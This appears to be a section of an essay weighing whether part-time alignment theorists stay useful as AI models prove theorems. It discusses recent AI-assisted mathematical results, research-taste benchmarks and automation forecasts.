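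Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, argues that jobs and funding discourage ambitious research, and thanks people who took risks on directions that came to nothing. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, replied that ambitious work takes researchers away from other work they could do. He was glad people had pursued the Alignment Research Center's agenda, but thought research into the inner workings of models had probably been bad for the field overall for that reason.

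His objection is weaker for part-time theorists than for professionals, because few of them would otherwise spend those ten hours on other safety research. But working alone does not guarantee that they pursue different ideas, as the entries to ARC's contest showed.

Unpaid work also diversifies the field's sources of support. Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations, because so many donors' wealth comes from AI. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading companies are to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One respondent relayed a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Such a crash could cut many safety organisations' budgets at once, while a researcher who has never needed a grant could carry on. But part-time researchers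 might also lose their day jobs, especially if they work in software. Some Anthropic employees reportedly believe that a slowdown in AI would bring down the whole economy.

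## Whether AI tools help or displace the part-time theorist

Someone with ten hours a week can pay for a subscription to an AI model and have it search the literature, attempt a proof and criticise a draft while they are at their day job. This should help people with few hours and no colleagues the most. But AI developers have stronger unreleased models and far more computing power, so they may be able to produce whatever a part-time theorist could produce with a chatbot, and do it sooner.

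In the earlier cost-effectiveness example, the full-time theorist had about six times as many research hours as the evening theorist. If AI summaries halve the 200 hours each spends reading, they have 1,820 and 380 research hours left, a ratio of less than five. Tools that save reading time therefore help the evening theorist proportionally more.

Suppose AI triples what the evening theorist produces per hour but leaves reading time unchanged. Organisations have similar tools, so they would have done more of this work anyway. If the share of the theorist's work that would not have happened otherwise falls from 80% to 20%, the theorist contributes 21 effective hours a year instead of 28, before subtracting the time other people spend checking the work. The tools help only if that share stays above about 27%.

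### Amateurs with a chatbot

In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, used a chatbot to settle a roughly 60-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers where no number divides another. For example, {2, 3, 5} is primitive, but {2, 3, 6} is not, because 2 divides 6. Erdős gave each set a score by adding up 1/(a × log a) for every number a in it. He conjectured that the highest possible score approaches 1 as the smallest number allowed in the set grows.

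Price gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro on an idle afternoon without knowing its history, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. His prompt, quoted in a discussion started by pr337h4m, *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, was only a few sentences long. In it, he told the model not to search the internet and asked for a full proof or disproof. The model worked for 80 minutes. Everyone who had tried the problem before had begun with the same standard steps, but the model used a formula from related areas of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply to it.

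Price chose the problem from a public website and sent the answer to Kevin Barreto, a second-year undergraduate at Cambridge. Barreto realised that the answer was special and told experts, including Jared Lichtman of Stanford, who had proved a related conjecture in his doctoral thesis but got stuck on this one. Lichtman called the model's raw proof "quite poor". He and Terence Tao had to work out what it meant before they could shorten it.

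Benjamin Grayzel, a master's student in computer science, used Gemini 3 Pro to find the first complete solution to another Erdős problem, according to Dartmouth's *Student Ideates with AI on a Longstanding Math Problem* (2026). These cases show that people without research jobs can get new theorems from models that anyone can use. They are weak evidence of how often this works, because people rarely report the problems a model failed to solve.

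OpenAI's October 2026 release of 372 mathematical results gives a better idea of the success rate. An unreleased model produced almost all of them with a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and that 63% of the 372 results were full solutions, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems. If a public model did as well, someone who tried one such problem a month would have roughly an even chance of solving at least one in a year.

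Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost the same, each full solution cost $1,700 to $17,000. Some hobbyists can afford that, but it is a trivial expense for a large organisation.

Alignment theory offers fewer opportunities of this kind, because a part-time theorist usually lacks two advantages that Price had. Erdős left more than 1,000 precisely stated questions, some of which mathematicians already cared about, and Price could count on experts to rework a badly written proof once they saw what it solved.

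### A counterexample anyone can check

A result that takes minutes to check gets an expert's attention more easily. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point to another point. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches small regions. The conjecture is that if this determinant is the same everywhere and is not zero, another polynomial map can undo the first one, so two different points can never land in the same place.

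Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives the map explicitly. It turns the point (x, y, z) into a point with these three coordinates:

- F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A short calculation shows that the Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map meets the conjecture's condition. But two different points land in the same place:

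| Starting point | F₁ | F₂ | F₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |

Finding the map was much harder than checking it. The determinant of a map like this could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant, and all of them have to be zero. Each of the map's three formulas has at most 120 coefficients to adjust, for a total of at most 360. Tao therefore thought brute force was highly unlikely to find such a map.

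Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the counterexample with proof software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement. They note that Alpöge credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question.

Alpöge is a professional, so his success is not evidence about amateurs. But an unknown person with the same three formulas could have convinced people without a reputation. The closest equivalent in alignment theory is Claude Opus 5's counterexample about natural latents, which people accepted even though the person who posted it did not understand the subject.

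### The computing gap

OpenAI used far more computing power on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. There is a $1 million prize for determining whether a smooth flow can "blow up". Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that mathematicians at OpenAI showed in September 2026 that it can. Their solution allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid.

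*AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (Conover, 2026) reports that OpenAI put thousands of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, and Leech and colleagues put the number at 10,000. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result in OpenAI's October release took 1 to 20 million tokens. The Navier–Stokes effort therefore used at least 6,500 times as many, well beyond what any hobbyist could afford.

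Two months later, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, proved that blowup can happen without an outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that they used an approach experts had thought might work. They built an approximate solution numerically, then used rigorous estimates to show that an exact one exists nearby.

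Their result shows that two people can compete with a company running many AI agents, but these two were hardly outsiders. They relied heavily on AI, and Alpöge worked at a leading AI company. On the day they released the proof, he also released a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, for which he had used an internal model. They also knew the mathematics well. For related results in September, the pair built on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. Tao (2026) wrote that the pair had spent weeks reworking the AI-assisted arguments into an acceptable form.

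A company's private model gives it an advantage only until the public can use an equally good one. By then, the company may have tried it on the obvious problems. At $100 to $1,000 an attempt, an organisation could try to prove 100 precisely stated lemmas for $10,000 to $100,000. Nobody seems to have done this for agent foundations, perhaps because few people have written lists of such lemmas.

AI tools threaten the case for small, checkable contributions more than they threaten the other positions. The features that make a task doable in scattered evenings also make it suitable for an AI agent. A part-time researcher who spends 100 hours proving a routine lemma by hand may now save a funded theorist only an afternoon of work.

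### Automating alignment theory

The largest published example in alignment theory comes from Resolution, whose researchers used AI agents to write a computer-checked proof of resolution of singularities (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 478*). Mathematicians have known this theorem since the 1960s. It lets them replace certain shapes that have sharp points or crossings with smooth ones in a controlled way. Singular learning theory depends on the theorem because the settings of a neural network that fit the data equally well often form such shapes.

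A researcher worked with agents on a short plan that people could follow and a 112-page plan that broke the proof into small steps. One agent then directed others, which did the mathematics, wrote the code and checked that the work was on track. This took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 and produced about 600,000 lines of Lean. Resolution has since used the result to extend parts of singular learning theory.

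The theorem was already known, so the immediate gain was a library that agents can build on, and nobody has yet shown that it makes an AI system safer. An evening theorist could not have paid for the project, which cost more than five times the $24,000 of earnings that a year of evenings was worth in the earlier example. But Resolution plans to publish openly by default, so someone who can use such a library can benefit from it without paying to build it.

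Lorell's machine-checked proof about natural latents shows that work on a smaller scale is also possible. Wentworth and Lorell had already defined natural latents and decided what to prove about them. The models helped with the part of the work that a computer could check.

### How well models judge research

Organisations will need people less if models can also decide what to work on. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of this ability on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared each model with the best expert attempt at each task. If an expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in ten, the model counted as twice as efficient.

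Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much. The leading models' efficiency on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The tasks did not require anyone to choose a problem, and each came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, an earlier model's efficiency fell by about half, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. None of the 540 AI submissions they classified contained a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions contained none either, so this is weak evidence that people are more inventive.

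In another test, models chose which of two AI safety research proposals was better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared their choices with the preferences of experienced researchers on 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while human researchers would agree an estimated 77% of the time and a coin toss 50%. The 77% estimate is for experienced researchers, however, and a self-taught part-time theorist might do no better than the model.

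Agents did much worse when they had to run a whole project. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each paper, the agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments. They did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers scored the agents' versions 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

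Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the problems the authors later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and continuing in the same direction.

This is much like Hobbhahn's account of an unsupervised project that keeps shrinking, so agents seem weakest where people working alone are weak too. But the AI reviewers' success is encouraging, because a person who gets the same criticism can take it seriously and change course without waiting months for an expert to read the draft.

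Two papers are a small sample, both were about experimental AI research, and the authors knew that an AI had written the submissions. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with a second model, it had nearly all the same problems, but developers have since released stronger models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended tasks. All three also worked on the study of the two papers and cite it, so their view is not independent evidence. Still, the mathematical results fit the same pattern, since nearly all answer questions that people had already stated precisely.

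### What a person can still add

Much of the work in alignment theory happens before anyone has a precise question to answer. A current model could probably find something like Snyder's four-action table in minutes, but somebody first had to decide that the two shutdown requirements were worth testing. Similarly, a computer could have checked any number of theorems about Harms's formula for corrigibility without revealing its flaw, because someone had to compare the formula with what it was supposed to mean.

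Faster proofs make these decisions more valuable. Suppose a project takes ten hours to define, 60 to prove and ten to compare with real AI systems. If a model cuts the proof to six hours, the project takes 26 hours instead of 80, and definition and comparison take up more than three-quarters of that time, up from a quarter. A researcher who is good at those two parts can now finish about three times as many projects, but one who was only good at proofs has much less to offer.

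Models can help with definitions too, and no experiment shows that people will stay better than models at writing them. Definitions are also slow to check, so AI pushes part-time theorists towards more valuable work whose value is much harder to prove.

Explaining AI-produced results may suit part-time theorists better. Mathematicians told Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, that they had learned little from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that people who understood the ideas behind OpenAI's 372 results could do many new things with them, though he admits in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that some may be happy to leave this to AI models too. Tao wrote this kind of explanation for the Jacobian counterexample, to make the map look less like a miracle. If AI models start to produce alignment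 theorems in bulk, funded theorists will need someone to work out which ones matter and why. A part-time theorist could do this one theorem at a time.

### When to start

All of this work loses its value if AI systems can soon do alignment theory without help. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how AI might speed up AI research, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the recent trend will continue and also applies to research at the leading laboratories.

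The table uses late 2028 as a short forecast for when AI systems can do the work alone, and the start of 2040 as a long one. Its figures are for a hypothetical researcher who starts in January 2027, adds 23 effective hours a year as in the earlier example, and adds nothing after the forecast date. The last column allows for two years of study first, which is about what Möhn wished he had done.

| Date of full automation | Effective hours if ready to contribute now | Effective hours after two years of study |
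|---|---|---|
| Late 2028 | 44 | 0 |
| Mid-2030 | 81 | 35 |
| Start of 2040 | 299 | 253 |

If the short forecast is right, a beginner who needs two years of study will contribute no research, however important the field becomes, so their decision should depend almost entirely on how likely they think the longer forecasts are. A trained mathematician would still have 44 hours under the short forecast. Those hours would do as much good as the 299 in the long forecast if each did about seven times as much. That could happen if people urgently need theory to decide whether to trust the first AI systems that do alignment research.

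Past forecasts are a reason not to rely on the distant dates. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week before Alpöge's proof, forecasters expected the hypothesis to be resolved in 2035. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Definitions in alignment theory are hard to test, so developing them may take longer to automate than proving theorems, though perhaps not much longer.

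Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees that little time is left but thinks it lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it could act independently across the real world. If this gap lasts a few years, people will still direct the research while AI does most of the technical work. A theorist with a good question could then do the equivalent of far more than 23 effective hours of work a year, even working evenings.

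A part-time theorist may do better to put off a routine proof until AI tools improve. Suppose the proof would take 100 hours now, or ten hours with the tools available in six months. At ten hours a week, someone who starts today finishes in week 10, and someone who waits finishes in week 27. Starting today takes 90 more hours of work and delivers the proof 17 weeks earlier, which is worthwhile only if somebody needs it that soon. While waiting, the theorist could ask the people who would use the proof whether its definitions are the right ones.
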